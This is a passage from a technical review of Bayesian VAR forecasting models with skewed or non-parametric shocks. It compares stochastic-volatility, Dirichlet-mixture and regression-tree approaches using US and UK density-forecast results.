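A constant γ can't make the shocks more skewed in some recessions than in others. Renzetti (2023), in *Modelling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Risk with Time Varying Skewness Stochastic Volatility Models*, and Kiss, Mazur and colleagues (2024), in *VAR Models with Fat Tails and Dynamic Asymmetry*, let the skewness parameter vary over time. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, go further and let past volatility and skewness affect output and inflation directly. Their shock is

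vₜ = δₜ|xₜ| + √λₜ · εₜ,  xₜ ~ N(0, 1)

and the VAR becomes

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + sum over l of (bₗ ln λₜ₋ₗ + aₗδₜ₋ₗ) + B⁻¹vₜ

where λₜ₋ₗ and δₜ₋ₗ now stand for the values of all the series. Since |xₜ| is never negative, a negative δₜ pulls the shock down by a random amount. It lowers the mean by 0.80 times its size, adds 0.36δₜ² to the variance and lengthens the lower tail. The log-volatilities and δ's depend on their own past values and on past values of the series. A recession can therefore raise volatility and lower δ in the following quarters, a connection that ordinary SV lacks.

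The drawback is the large number of coefficients. With three series, each lag of the volatilities and skewness parameters adds 18 coefficients to the VAR, and each lag of the series adds 18 to the equations for volatility and skewness. Ferreira and colleagues address this partly with very long samples, starting in 1875 for the United States and 1920 for the United Kingdom. Their series are output growth, inflation and the spread between corporate and government bond yields.

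The evaluation covers forecasts from 1975 onwards, uses revised data and compares the full model with two alternatives. One had normal shocks but kept the effect of volatility on the series. The other had shocks whose skewness changed over time, but no links between volatility or skewness and the series. The UK scores in the table give more weight to the tails. A ratio below 1 favours the full model.

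| CRPS of the full model relative to | Output, 1 quarter | Output, 4 quarters | Output, 8 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters | Inflation, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks, US | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Skewed shocks without links, US | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Normal shocks, UK, tail-weighted | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
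| Skewed shocks without links, UK, tail-weighted | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The US results are evidence for skewed shocks over normal ones, but not for the links that distinguish this model from its predecessors. The 45 percent improvement in density forecasts of US inflation one quarter ahead is suspiciously large, because the two models' point forecast errors differ by only 4 percent. If forecast errors are normal and the skewed model's densities have the right width, the normal model's densities must be almost four times too wide, which makes it a weak benchmark. Ferreira and colleagues did not test ordinary SV without the volatility terms in the VAR, so their comparison can't show that skewness improves on the SV models forecasters normally use.

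For US output, the gain of 4 or 5 percent disappears when the CRPS gives more weight to the tails. The full model is then 3 percent worse than the normal one at one quarter ahead and 9 percent worse at eight. It also does worse on the tail-weighted log score, and 99 percent of that shortfall comes from the pandemic quarters. It does better on that score than the model with skewed shocks and no links, but the entire advantage comes from the pandemic.

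The gains for UK inflation are more consistent, and the links do help there. Part of the gain comes from better-centred forecast distributions, since point forecast errors were 5 to 12 percent smaller than without the links.

### Shocks with no fixed form

Each of these models commits the forecaster to a particular kind of skewness. Huber and Koop (2023), in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*, instead let the data determine the shape. They split the errors into two parts:

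uₜ = wₜ + vₜ,  vₜ ~ N(0, Λₜ)

The second part has separate log-volatilities for each series, as in SV. The first comes from a mixture of normal distributions with no upper limit on their number:

p(wₜ) = η₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + η₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

The weights η add up to one. A component with a large Σⱼ produces fat tails, and differences between the means produce skewness. For example, a series that follows N(0, 1) in 95 percent of quarters and has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 3 in the rest has a skewness of −1.3. Enough components can approximate any distribution. The model also does not depend on the order of the variables, because no triangular matrix determines the covariances.

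A Dirichlet process prior keeps the number of components small. The prior probability that a quarter is assigned a new component, given the assignments of the other T − 1 quarters, is α/(T − 1 + α). With 249 quarters and α at its prior mean of 0.5, this is 0.2 percent. In a seven-variable version without SV, Huber and Koop found four components with 95 percent probability. One covers most quarters, another covers the volatile periods around the early 1970s, 1980 and 2008, and the other two cover only the pandemic. In simulations with normal shocks and constant variance, the model correctly used a single component.

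Their forecasts run from the first quarter of 1977 to the first quarter of 2022, using 4, 7 or 28 US series. The benchmark is the 28-variable model with SV and a single normal component. On the joint log score for GDP growth, inflation and unemployment, the mixture models with SV beat this benchmark at every model size, both one quarter and one year ahead. Most of the gains came during the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the 4-variable mixture model beat the benchmark.

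That comparison changes both the size of the VAR and the distribution of the shocks. Subtracting the score of the normal SV model of the same size isolates the effect of the mixture.

| Change in log score from the mixture, with SV | 4 series | 7 series | 28 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| GDP growth, 1 year | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
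| Inflation, 1 year | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.46 | 1.24 | 0.06 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

For GDP growth one quarter ahead, normal shocks gave better density forecasts at every model size, although the mixture's point forecasts were more accurate. The mixture modestly improved inflation density forecasts in five of six cases. Its largest gains were for unemployment, which jumped in spring 2020, so those gains may depend heavily on one or two quarters.

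The mixture didn't help with the lower tail of output either. Its score for the 10 percent quantile of GDP growth was within about 3 percent of the normal model's at every size and horizon, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

The pandemic components are also estimated from little data. With 28 series, each component has 28 means and 406 variances and covariances. When only a few quarters belong to a component, the prior determines most of these parameters.

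### Regression trees

Regression trees relax the assumption that the equations are linear as well. A tree divides the data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the financial conditions index is above some threshold, and makes a separate prediction for each group. Bayesian additive regression trees sum many small trees, with a prior that limits each tree's contribution. Huber and Koop cite several VARs that use them for the conditional mean. The one in *Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, by Clark, Huber and colleagues, also uses them for the error variances.

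Such a model can lower expected growth and raise its variance as soon as credit tightens, whereas SV raises the variance only after large errors have appeared. But the forecaster has to estimate that response from very few observations. A split that isolates the tightest 5 percent of 200 quarters contains only ten quarters, which probably come from two or three episodes. Trees also extrapolate poorly, because they give the same prediction for every value past the last threshold.

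### How much can a few shocks reveal about skewness?

With 250 independent normal shocks, the standard error of the sample skewness is √(6/250), or 0.15. A true skewness of −0.5 would then be easy to detect, but fat tails make the estimate far less reliable because skewness depends on the cubes of the shocks. A single shock of −6 added to 249 symmetric shocks with a variance of 1 moves the sample skewness from zero to about −0.6, and a shock of +6 in the next quarter moves it back to zero.

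During the pandemic, US GDP growth was −37.4 percent at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2020 and 29.1 percent in the third, on the log scale used by Carriero and colleagues. These quarters are strong evidence that extreme shocks occur, but they do little to show whether such shocks are more often negative. Forecasters of output still have to judge that mainly from a handful of earlier recessions, in which skewness, fat tails and a rise in volatility can each explain the large negative errors.
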